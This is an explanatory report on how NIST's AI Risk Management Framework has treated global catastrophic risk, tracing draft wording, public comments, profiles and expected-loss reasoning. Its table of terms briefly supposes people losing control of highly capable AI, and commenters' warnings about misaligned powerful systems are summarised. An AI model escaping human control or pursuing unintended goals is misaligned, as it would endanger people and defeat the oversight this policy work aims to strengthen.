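# Global catastrophic risk in national AI risk-management frameworks

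## What is a national AI risk-management framework, and what is a global catastrophic risk?

A national AI risk-management framework is a document in which a government advises organisations on how to find, assess and deal with the risks of the AI systems they build or use. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency in the US Department of Commerce. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it. Much of the text concerns harms on the scale of a single product, such as discriminatory decisions or leaks of private data.

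A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm humanity worldwide. Pandemics and nuclear war are familiar examples, and some researchers and governments now count AI among the possible causes. People disagree about whether a framework for trustworthy and responsible AI should name such risks, and how it could.

President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, and NIST's *Super intelligence* page still lists the AI RMF under its old name.

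### Guidance, law and international standards

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Risk management is a cycle in which an organisation identifies what could go wrong, rates each risk by likelihood and severity, treats the risks that matter, and monitors the results, because the system and its uses change.

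Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Its staff might identify the danger that the tool ranks some very ill patients too low. They would estimate how often this could happen and how badly it would hurt those patients. To treat this risk, they might have a nurse review every low ranking, and afterwards they would compare the rankings with what happened to the patients. Some danger would remain, which risk managers call residual risk. The hospital has to decide whether this residual risk is within its risk tolerance, the level of risk it is prepared to accept.

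No organisation has to use the AI RMF. NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone for ignoring its advice. A legislature, by contrast, sets duties in law, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of its online guide to the AI RMF, points out that legal requirements can mandate documentation and disclosure, for instance on data privacy. A legislature can also forbid any risk above a stated size. NIST sets no such limit and instead advises organisations to follow existing legal or sector rules and, where there are none, to define a reasonable risk tolerance themselves.

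An international standard is a third kind of document. ISO/IEC 23894, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard, to AI. It is also voluntary guidance, and its content overlaps heavily with the AI RMF. The main difference is that committees of experts from many national standards bodies negotiate an ISO/IEC text, whereas a single government agency controls the AI RMF and can change it when national policy changes. But NIST took its definition of risk management from ISO 31000 and has committed to keep aligning the AI RMF with international standards.

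### How the AI RMF works

NIST wrote the AI RMF at the direction of Congress, under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The work took 18 months. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The framework covers every sector and type of AI system. It is meant for both developers, who build a model or system, and deployers, who put it to use.

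The first half sets out what NIST means by trustworthy AI. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
- safety
- security and resilience: it resists attack and copes with unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results
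- explainability and interpretability: people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It warns that the characteristics can conflict; for example, a technique that protects privacy can make a system less accurate. Catastrophic risk fits most naturally under safety. In the definition NIST adopts, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death.

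The first half also sorts harms into three levels: harm to people, to organisations and to ecosystems. *Framing AI risks*, a web guide that reproduces NIST's chart in simplified form, gives examples of each. Harm to people can affect anything from one person's civil liberties to society as a whole. Harm to an organisation includes security breaches and damage to its reputation. "Ecosystems" here include the global financial system and supply chains as well as the natural environment. The chart therefore covers world-scale harm, but it sorts harms by who or what suffers them, not by severity. A delayed shipment and a worldwide collapse of trade would both count as harm to a supply chain.

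The second half is the Core, which divides risk management into four functions, each with categories and subcategories. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists six categories and 19 subcategories under the Govern function.

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and culture. One subcategory calls for an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, and another for contingency plans in case a high-risk system from an outside supplier fails.
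- **Map** establishes the context: what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate.
- **Measure** covers testing and monitoring. Before deployment, for example, an organisation should demonstrate that a system's residual risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely.
- **Manage** is where the organisation acts on what it has learned. In the summary in arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page for software architects, it means prioritising risks, responding to them and recovering from them.

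Each subcategory describes an outcome and leaves the method open. NIST says the Core is not a checklist, and an organisation with few resources may pick only some of the subcategories. Most users would begin with Govern and then go to Map, returning to each function as circumstances change.

The AI RMF has two kinds of supplement, the Playbook and profiles. The Playbook is an online guide, also voluntary, in which NIST suggests concrete actions and further reading for each subcategory. A profile adapts the AI RMF to one technology, sector or use. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, mentions a profile for generative AI, which produces text or images. NIST has also issued a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

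### One subcategory: Map 5.1

Under Map 5.1, an organisation records how likely and how large each impact of its system could be, including benefits as well as harms. NIST lists the evidence to use: the system's expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the team, and "other data".

The suggested actions are in *Map*, another chapter of NIST's Playbook. The organisation first chooses a scale for rating impacts, which can be as simple as red, amber and green or based on simulations, and applies it uniformly to all its AI systems. It records the likelihood and magnitude of benefits and harms against the trustworthiness characteristics. It repeats its tests at key stages and uses red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail or misbehave. The organisation then uses the estimates to make a "go/no-go" decision on deployment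 and, if it goes ahead, to help decide how much testing the system gets.

This works well for the hospital because other hospitals have used similar tools, some failures are on public record, and the staff can estimate how many patients a bad ranking might affect. It works less well for an unprecedented disaster, which has no incident reports, so an organisation would have to rely on the catch-all of other data. Scale is also a problem, because a red-amber-green chart can give the same red rating to a system that might kill one patient and a system that might contribute to a million deaths.

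Map 5.1 does not prevent an organisation from adding a higher grade. The Playbook's reading list for Map 5.1 includes a 2022 paper by Anthony Barrett and three co-authors on standards for catastrophic AI risks. The AI RMF mentions "catastrophic risks" in a sentence on when to halt development but does not define the term there.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

The term "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition, as Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) acknowledge in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early survey of the subject. They use it loosely for a risk that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. By their rough markers, a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars qualifies, even if some region of the world escapes it. They deliberately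 leave the thousandfold range in between vague.

Past events have reached even the upper marker. Bostrom and Ćirković count the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars among past global catastrophes.

They describe the severity of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is how many people it affects, from one person to all future generations. Intensity is how badly it affects them, which can be barely noticeable, endurable, or terminal. Terminal covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. A risk counts as global catastrophic when its scope is global or wider and its intensity is at least endurable. Probability plays no part in that classification, so a very unlikely event can still be a global catastrophic risk. Baum (2009) notes in a review of the book that such an event can also be a large risk in the ordinary sense, because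 risk is generally the product of probability and magnitude. For example, an event that would kill 10 million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year amounts to an average of 10,000 deaths a year.

US law has defined global catastrophic risk since December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The definition, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, contains no numbers. It covers the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The Act does not name AI, but AI plainly fits that last description.

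The Act puts duties on the government, not on companies. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency must coordinate an assessment of these risks and report to Congress every ten years, with expert estimates of likelihood and consequences over the next 30 years. They must consult, among others, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who heads NIST. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has published the first assessment. So when NIST released the AI RMF, a month after the Act became law, a federal definition of global catastrophic risk already existed, and NIST's head had a part in assessing such risks.

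Several AI laws and standards use "catastrophic risk", without the word "global", for much smaller harms, so readers need to know which definition a writer is using.

### Existential, systemic and correlated risk

Three neighbouring terms often appear alongside global catastrophic risk, sometimes as if they meant the same thing.

| Term | What defines it | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk | Serious harm to humanity on a world scale | A small group uses an AI model to design a pathogen, and the pandemic kills 20 million people |
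| Existential risk | Human extinction or, in wider definitions, a permanent and drastic loss | People lose control of highly capable AI systems, and humanity dies out |
| Systemic risk | Harm that arises from, or spreads through, connections between systems | One bank's AI trading system sells heavily, other banks' systems react to the falling prices by selling too, and the losses spread |
| Correlated failure | Many systems or users fail together because they share a model, supplier, data source or weakness | Thousands of companies build products on the same AI model, and a hidden flaw in it disables all the products on the same day |

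The first two terms describe how bad the outcome is. Existential risks are the most extreme global catastrophic risks, but definitions differ on which outcomes qualify. Bostrom and Ćirković include outcomes that humanity survives in a permanently and drastically worse condition, while Congress confined the term to extinction. For example, Bostrom and Ćirković would call it an existential catastrophe if a dictatorship used AI surveillance to rule the whole world forever, but under the Act this would be at most a global catastrophic one.

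Systemic risk and correlated failure describe how harm happens, and either can be minor. If one faulty update makes a thousand shops' chatbots promise the wrong refund, the failure is correlated and nobody is seriously hurt. Systemic risk requires systems that respond to one another, as in the bank example, while correlated failure can affect products that may have no link except the model inside them, as in the example of the hidden flaw. Real events can combine the two. A flaw in a shared model might stop payments at many banks at once, and the missing payments might then cause firms that never used the model to fail.

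These mechanisms can also lead to the largest harms. The book chapter *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that existential catastrophes could come from several social and natural processes acting together, as well as from the single dramatic cause that accounts of existential risk often start with. Many of these processes would not look like even a global catastrophic risk on their own. An organisation that looks only for a single disastrous event could miss risks of this kind.

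The European Union's AI Act and NIST use the word "systemic" differently. In the Act, it has a special meaning tied to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. NIST uses the word in its ordinary sense when it says that AI risks can be "systemic or localized".

### Whether to name such risks, and in what form

On its face, the AI RMF already covers global catastrophic risks, since NIST's definition of risk has no upper limit on magnitude. But Map 5.1 applies to the impacts that an organisation has identified, and each organisation decides where to look. Some people want frameworks like this to name global catastrophic risks because they doubt that many organisations will look this far without a prompt. Others object for several reasons, including that the risks are too uncertain to rate and that the prompt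 would also go to organisations like the hospital, which can do little about them.

If the answer is yes, NIST could add a sentence to the main text, write a new subcategory, extend the Playbook, or publish a separate profile. A sentence in the main text would address every user of the AI RMF, while NIST could direct a profile at the few companies that develop the most capable models.

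## What has the US framework said about catastrophic risk since 2021?

NIST published four versions of the AI RMF between December 2021 and January 2023: a concept paper, two drafts and the final text. The concept paper presented catastrophic risk as a problem that organisations should learn to analyse. The first draft omitted that passage. The second draft used the term again, but as a reason to stop work on an AI system, and the final text keeps a slightly altered version of that advice.

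### What commenters asked for in 2021

On 29 July 2021 NIST invited the public to comment on what the framework should contain. It asked, among other things, about the greatest challenges in managing AI risks, and several groups named catastrophic risk.

Baum replied for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and asked for "explicit consideration of catastrophic risks". He saw such risks in AI that runs critical infrastructure, in the most advanced systems with broad capabilities, and in deliberate misuse. He also suggested defining risk as probability multiplied by consequence, and counting harm to society among the consequences. If a company counts only its own losses, an accident that kills a thousand people and one that kills ten million could look equally bad to it, since either would bankrupt it.

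Researchers at UC Berkeley wanted NIST to include global catastrophic risks among societal-scale issues, alongside risks to democracy and human rights.

The comment that most clearly influenced NIST's text came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies. Its *Response to the request for Information* proposes "two lenses" for risks that are unlikely but very large. The first is the combined effect of small or rare harms when an AI system is used on a massive scale. For example, a self-driving car might have a fault that appears only in conditions that developers find hard to anticipate. If the fault causes one crash in ten million journeys, a single owner will probably never see it, but a fleet that makes 20 million journeys a day will average two such crashes a day.

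The second lens is alignment, which means ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Institute argued that powerful general systems could become extremely unsafe or unpredictable without it, and cited researchers who think some alignment failures could threaten human survival. It wanted NIST to include catastrophic and existential risks in the framework and to call for planning in proportion to their expected impact.

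### The concept paper of December 2021

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) contains a passage so close to the Institute's that NIST almost certainly took it from there.

| Part of the passage | Future of Life Institute, 2021 | NIST, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | "One of the greatest challenges in managing AI risks" | "An example" of the "unique challenges" |
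| Type of effect | "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" | The same words |
| Possible outcomes | "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" | "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society" |
| First task | To manage aggregate risks from "low probability, high consequence effects" | The same words |
| Second task | To ensure the alignment of "evermore powerful advanced or general AI systems" | To ensure the alignment of "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" |

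NIST cut the words "or even existential". This removed the prompt to think about human extinction, but it did not strictly narrow the subject, because existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks. The new phrase "costly outcomes" broadened the passage, since an expensive software failure is costly too. NIST also cut "or general", the Institute's reference to systems that can do many different tasks.

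NIST kept the phrase "aggregate risks" but left out the Institute's explanation. The Institute meant harm that adds up across society. A reader who had not seen the example of the cars could easily take the phrase to mean the total of one organisation's risks.

The passage was in the concept paper's overview, and NIST's sample categories for Map, Measure, Manage and Govern did not mention catastrophic risk. NIST had described a challenge but had not yet suggested how an organisation should address it.

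Even so, some commenters welcomed the passage in early 2022. The Future of Life Institute (2022) thanked NIST for including it and argued that a tool without these ideas would do its users "a disservice". *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, from researchers at CSER at the University of Cambridge, recommended that NIST keep the language in the next draft and develop it further. Its main advice was to keep the proposed framework "and not water it down". The US technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, also agreed with the passage but doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough to create trust in AI systems.

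The Institute also asked NIST for clear guidance on when an organisation should stop developing a system or refrain from deploying it.

### The first draft, March 2022

NIST released the first full draft on 17 March 2022. NIST said the draft built on the concept paper and incorporated feedback, but it omitted the paper's passage on catastrophic risk and the point about alignment.

NIST did not explain the cut in its introduction to the draft. All the comments above favoured the passage, but NIST also received others. It may have cut the passage because it had expected from the start to leave out aspects of trustworthiness that were "not sufficiently developed" for a first version. The Future of Life Institute had found that statement alarming in 2021 because people could disagree about what counts as sufficient.

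The draft still touched on catastrophic risk. Its chart of harms gave large-scale damage to the financial system or the global supply chain as an example. A sentence on measurement described some risks as improbable in the near future and yet as having "a high likelihood for adverse impacts", which is close to a contradiction. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, found this unclear and suggested that NIST say instead that such risks "could cause very high adverse impacts if they occur".

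Barrett and colleagues, who were affiliated with UC Berkeley, also objected to NIST's statement that the framework would respond to new risks as they emerged "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance". They accepted that adapting to new information is often sensible when uncertainty is large, but argued that it is not enough on its own for an event that people have already identified as catastrophic and irreversible. For example, a company can correct a biased hiring tool after the first complaints, but it cannot undo a pandemic that its model helped to cause. NIST removed the words about enumerating risks from its next draft.

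### The objections of April 2022

Three groups asked NIST to restore the passage on catastrophic risk. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) called catastrophic risk to society the draft's most important omission. They argued that the potential impact deserves attention even if the likelihood is low. The Future of Life Institute asked NIST to include the idea again in version 1.0.

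Barrett and colleagues gave a more technical reason. They warned that one weakness in a recent general-purpose model, such as GPT-3 or PaLM, could cause failures in several high-stakes fields at once. They added that it is cheaper to deal with a risk early than late.

Both GovAI and the Berkeley group argued from precedent. NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, includes a scale for rating an event's impact on an organisation, individuals or the nation, and the highest level is a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect". Barrett and colleagues noted that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers users to a catalogue of security controls, which in turn refers them to SP 800-30. NIST was therefore already prompting organisations to consider catastrophic effects, and had little basis for objecting to the term.

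The precedent gives weaker support for covering global catastrophes. In the guide, as quoted by Schuett and Anderljung, major financial loss to an organisation or harm to individuals involving loss of life can be enough for the top rating. An accident that kills one person might therefore qualify, whereas Bostrom and Ćirković place the threshold for a global catastrophe somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths.

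Schuett and Anderljung also asked NIST to write or commission guidance on assessing catastrophic risks. Some of the Berkeley researchers were already writing such guidance themselves, and *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offered it to users of the framework.

Other comments were about when to stop building or deploying an AI system. The March draft briefly discussed unacceptable risks, which raise the question of whether anyone should build or deploy a system "at all", rather than how to manage it better. Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to keep and expand this discussion so that organisations would consider avoiding such systems entirely. The Future of Life Institute repeated its request for guidance on stopping. It added that organisations should not offset a system's harms against its benefits, because a large expected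 profit could then hide a serious danger.

### The August 2022 draft and the final sentence

NIST did not restore the concept paper's passage in its second draft, of 18 August 2022. It did write that where a system presents the highest risk, including where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has dealt with the risks.

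NIST had therefore provided the requested advice on when to stop, but had only partly met the request on catastrophic risk. The concept paper had called for organisations to pay attention to unlikely, very large harms that they could otherwise overlook. The new sentence applies once an organisation has concluded that a catastrophic risk exists, and does not help it find one.

NIST changed the sentence in five places for the final version, which appears in *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of AI RMF 1.0 that explains how NIST understands risk.

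| August 2022 | January 2023 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "In some cases" | "In cases" | The advice applies to every case that fits the description |
| "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | A limit replaces a ranking |
| "where" | "such as where" | The conditions that follow become examples, so other situations can also justify a stop |
| "negative impacts are imminent" | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | A trivial harm is no longer enough |
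| "sufficiently mitigated" | "sufficiently managed" | An organisation may have more ways to meet the condition for resuming work |

Changing "highest" to "unacceptable" fixed a flaw in the August sentence. Every organisation has a highest risk, even if all its systems are harmless, so a firm whose riskiest system recommends films could have read the sentence as a reason to worry about that system. Under the final wording, the risk has to exceed what is acceptable.

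NIST's advice to stop when risks reach an unacceptable level is a partial exception to its general policy, which otherwise leaves risk tolerance to existing rules and to the organisations themselves. NIST lists the presence of catastrophic risks as an example of an unacceptable level, so an organisation that follows the advice cannot decide that such a risk is tolerable and carry on. Tech Policy Press' *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* also presents the advice as a qualification to the general policy. It slightly overstates the point by describing a stop as an alternative to mitigation, because NIST's stop is temporary and mitigation is one way to end it.

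The change from "mitigated" to "managed" could weaken the sentence. Mitigating a risk means reducing its likelihood or harm, while managing it is broader. In the concept paper, NIST wrote that organisations could manage a risk so that it is "avoided, mitigated, shared, transferred, or accepted". Read literally, a developer could declare a catastrophic risk accepted, or insure against it, and resume work without making anyone outside the company safer. The August wording did not allow this. NIST may only have wanted to match the name of its Manage function, and the word "sufficiently" counts against such a loose reading.

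NIST also moved the sentence from under risk tolerance in the August draft to under risk prioritisation in the final text. A reviewer at Avanade, a technology consultancy, had commented on the draft that priorities come from measuring risks and that tolerance is a separate matter. The move is consistent with that comment, but it separates the one limit NIST suggests from its discussion of limits.

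### What the final text leaves undefined

NIST gives no threshold for "catastrophic", whether in deaths, money or geographical reach, and its advice depends heavily on the definition. For example, a company might be developing a surgical robot that could, in rare cases, kill a patient. If one death is catastrophic, as the scale in SP 800-30 may allow, the company should stop, and so should the makers of many ordinary medical devices. If the word refers only to global catastrophes, the advice matters mainly to the few companies whose models might contribute to one. NIST probably intended a threshold between these two.

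The sentence also does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be for a catastrophic risk to be present. The other two conditions are about harm that is imminent or already occurring, but the third is about a risk, which NIST defines as a combination of a harm's size and its likelihood. If a developer's tests suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model will help someone cause a pandemic, a cautious reader would conclude that a catastrophic risk is present. The text also supports the reading that such a small chance does not belong in a list with harms that are imminent or occurring.

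NIST introduces the advice by referring to the risks that "the organization determines to be highest". A developer therefore decides whether its own project meets an undefined condition, and it bears the cost of stopping if it does.

NIST does not explain what it means to stop "in a safe manner" either. The phrase makes sense for the hospital with the tool that ranks emergency patients, where staff should have another way to rank patients before they switch the tool off. It is harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, because the developer can stop offering the files but cannot recall the copies that people already have.

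Two other statements in the same part of the framework make the sentence harder to apply. The framework warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations cannot prevent every failure. This is reasonable advice for everyday errors, but an organisation might also apply it to a failure that nobody could recover from. The framework also admits that a risk-management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where people have not settled what level of risk is tolerable. People have not agreed on a tolerable level for the risk of a global catastrophe from AI.

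The sentence has no direct counterpart in the Core, and none of the subcategories under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage uses the word "catastrophic". A team that skipped the explanatory first half and worked through only the Core would not see the word, but would still have to decide whether development should proceed.

Part of the 2021 passage survives elsewhere. The concept paper had singled out effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) keeps these four properties but pairs each with its opposite, saying that AI risks can be lasting or brief, likely or unlikely, "systemic or localized", and large or small in their impact. The description now covers all AI risks and no longer draws attention to the neglected kind that the concept paper described.

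### The Generative AI Profile, 2024

NIST next addressed severe harms in July 2024, when it published a profile of the AI RMF for generative AI. The profile lists 12 risks that are unique to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse.

The only catastrophic risk among the 12 in NIST's Generative AI Profile is easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST cited research finding that language models at the time gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offered, and noted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment.

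Three more could contribute to a catastrophe, though NIST did not present them mainly in that way:

- **Information security** includes the use of AI to find weaknesses in software and attack it. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network could do great harm.
- **Value chain and component integration** covers faults in data, models and software from outside suppliers, which can pass into many products.
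- **Harmful bias and homogenisation** includes the danger that AI outputs become too uniform. If many organisations rely on one model, they may also repeat the same mistake.

The remaining eight risks are confabulation (false statements that a model presents confidently), violent or hateful content, data privacy, environmental impacts, the way people and AI systems work together, information integrity, intellectual property, and obscene or abusive content. These risks can be serious, and some could affect whole societies, but their typical harm is far smaller than a global catastrophe.

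The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, asked NIST for a separate category on misalignment, but the final list does not include one. Schuett and Anderljung had made a similar request in 2022, proposing alignment with human values and intentions as a guiding principle for the AI RMF. The concept paper's clause on the alignment of ever more powerful systems remains the most direct statement NIST made on the subject while developing the framework, but the clause does not appear in any final text.

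The omission follows from NIST's decision to limit the profile to risks with an existing empirical basis and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. NIST could include AI help with weapons because researchers had begun to measure it. A future loss of control over AI was harder to include, since nobody could observe it in 2024. The limit also excluded many of the unprecedented events that the 2021 commenters had in mind.

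Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints NIST's explanation that its public working group focused on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. Most of the actions suggested in NIST's profile address these subjects. Testing and disclosure are useful against catastrophic misuse, but the profile has no separate procedure for deciding when a severe risk is too high. NIST planned to add more risks and actions in later revisions.

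### The revision ordered in 2025

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which instructs NIST to revise the AI RMF. NIST says the revision is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

None of these subjects overlaps with the sentence on catastrophic risks, so NIST could carry out the order without changing that sentence. The order would affect other parts of the framework, such as the Govern category on workforce diversity. It may also affect the Generative AI Profile, which covers false information and environmental impacts, if NIST decides to align the two documents. The profile's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would not be affected.

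The Plan covers severe risks from AI in other sections, as a matter of national security. It recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. It assigns this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests advanced models and works with the leading developers. The administration therefore did not reject the view that AI could cause extreme harm, but it did not ask NIST to add the subject to the general framework that every organisation can use.

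That division leaves NIST some freedom. A revision is an obvious chance to define "catastrophic" or restore part of the 2021 passage, and the list of removals doesn't forbid either change. But NIST isn't required to make them, and it could also delete or weaken the existing sentence.

### Work outside the main text in 2026

On 7 April 2026, with the revision still under way, NIST published the concept note for its critical-infrastructure profile, which is meant to direct infrastructure operators towards specific practices to consider when they use AI. In 2021, Baum had named AI in critical infrastructure as one source of catastrophic risk.

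A profile of this kind could deal with some large harms better than the general framework can. The operator of an electricity grid knows which failures would cut off power to millions of people, and can plan for them. But operators are mostly deployers, so they cannot do much about a dangerous capability in a general-purpose model that another company has built. A profile for them would also not address the use of such a model to design a weapon.

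Other work has no formal place in the AI RMF. NIST IR 8621 is about managing incidents that have occurred or are under way, while the AI RMF is mostly about anticipating them. A separate draft is about measuring uplift, the extra ability to do harm that AI gives a person compared with other available tools. In August NIST released the first draft of a method for testing AI systems, NIST AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage process that organisations can use to design evaluations for their own objectives. An organisation could use the method to test for catastrophic capabilities, but only if it had already made that an objective.

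In October NIST also revised its guidance on how technology risks fit into an organisation's overall management. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the fields the guidance covers, along with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. The aim is to express all these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them and allocate money.

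This is a practical aim, but it fits global catastrophic risk poorly. In a comment on NIST's March 2022 draft, the Avanade reviewer had warned that programmes for managing an organisation's risks focus on harm to the organisation, so adding AI to them could lead people to ignore harm to everyone else. Such a programme would record a disaster that destroyed the company and killed millions only as the loss of the company. The AI RMF itself is broader because it directly covers harm to people and society.

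NIST does not appear to have published a revised AI RMF by early December 2026. In August, its website still described the new version as in progress. In November, Saxton's paper *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) still used the old version, matching a private set of AI controls to the 72 items of the 2023 Core. NIST's general advice on catastrophic risk remains the sentence it published in January 2023.

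## Why include harms that are unlikely but extremely severe?

An event can be very unlikely and still account for much of the harm that people should expect from a technology. This is the central argument for naming global catastrophic risks in a framework such as the AI RMF. It rests on the formula that Baum proposed in *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, with harm to society counted in the consequence:

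risk = probability × consequence

Multiplying a harm's yearly probability by its magnitude gives the expected loss per year. Engineers, businesses and public-health agencies already use versions of this formula. The AI RMF also combines probability and magnitude, but an organisation can do that without multiplying them, and the choice of method makes a large difference for rare events.

Asteroids show why rare events can matter. In *The Big One* (2007), a review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Parson explains that an asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 50 to 100 million years and would kill most or all people. Averaged over time, asteroids of all sizes cause an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest strikes. Ten-metre asteroids arrive more than once a year but explode high in the atmosphere, so a planner who considered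 only the most likely strikes would miss nearly all the expected deaths.

### Why a company's own risk is smaller than society's

Suppose an AI company's model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. If the company has only $10 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $1 million a year. The table uses the same probability for disasters of different sizes and assumes that the company pays for all the damage until its money runs out.

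| Cost of the disaster | Society's expected loss per year | The company's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $1 million |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $1 million |

For damage up to $10 billion, the company has the same financial reason as society to prevent the disaster. Beyond that point its own loss stops growing, so at $10 trillion, the upper marker that Bostrom and Ćirković use for a global catastrophe, society's expected loss is a thousand times the company's.

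The gap in the table comes from limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts, so victims cannot recover more than the company and its insurers can pay. The gap may be wider in practice, because some of the harm is an external cost, which falls on people outside the company and which the company is not made to pay. For example, victims of a pandemic might be unable to prove that a particular AI model helped cause it, and the company could then avoid paying even if it had the money.

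This affects which safeguards a company buys. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster. It saves society an expected $50 million a year, ten times its cost, but saves the company only $500,000. A company that considers only its own losses would not buy it.

The example simplifies real companies. Managers may care about strangers' lives, or fear prison and disgrace. A larger company also has more to lose. If it had $500 billion at stake, its expected loss from the trillion-dollar disaster would be half of society's. But even that company would bear only a twentieth of a $10 trillion loss.

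If the company counted harm to society, it would see that the safeguard is worth buying. It would still have to pay for the safeguard, and whether voluntary guidance can persuade a company to act against its financial interest is a separate question.

### How a rating grid can hide a catastrophe

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying probabilities by losses. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell contains a risk rating.

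NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which covers information security, contains a five-by-five grid of this kind. The guide rates an event with very low likelihood and very high impact as "Low". The table compares three events for a company that regards $1 million as a significant loss and $1,000 as a minor one.

| Event | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Expected loss per year |
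|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 trillion disaster, once in 10,000 years | Very low | Very high | Low | $100 million |
| A $1 million fault, twice a year | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | $2 million |
| A $1,000 error, 200 times a year | Very high | Low | Low | $200,000 |

The disaster has fifty times the expected loss of the fault but gets a lower rating. It gets the same rating as the routine error, although its expected loss is 500 times as large. NIST describes a low risk as an event that could be expected to have a "limited" adverse effect, which makes the disaster's low rating even stranger.

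NIST's scales can give an extremely severe risk a low rating, mainly because their top and bottom levels are too broad. For accidents, the lowest likelihood level covers everything that happens less than once in ten years, so an event expected every 11 years and one expected every 10,000 years get the same likelihood rating. The highest impact level has no upper limit, so a disaster at the lowest likelihood level would be rated "Low" whether it cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

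NIST's procedure can produce a somewhat higher rating. Before using the grid, an organisation combines the chance that an event occurs with the chance that it does harm if it occurs. Because the disaster would almost certainly do harm, NIST's sample table for this step raises its likelihood from "very low" to "low". The final rating becomes "Moderate", which only matches the rating of the $1 million fault. NIST also allows other rules, including one that uses only the chance of occurrence and leaves the rating at "Low".

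An organisation might also exclude the disaster before placing it on the grid. NIST lists guidance on levels of likelihood "needing no further consideration" among the inputs to an assessment. An organisation that set this cut-off at one in a thousand per year would never rate the disaster.

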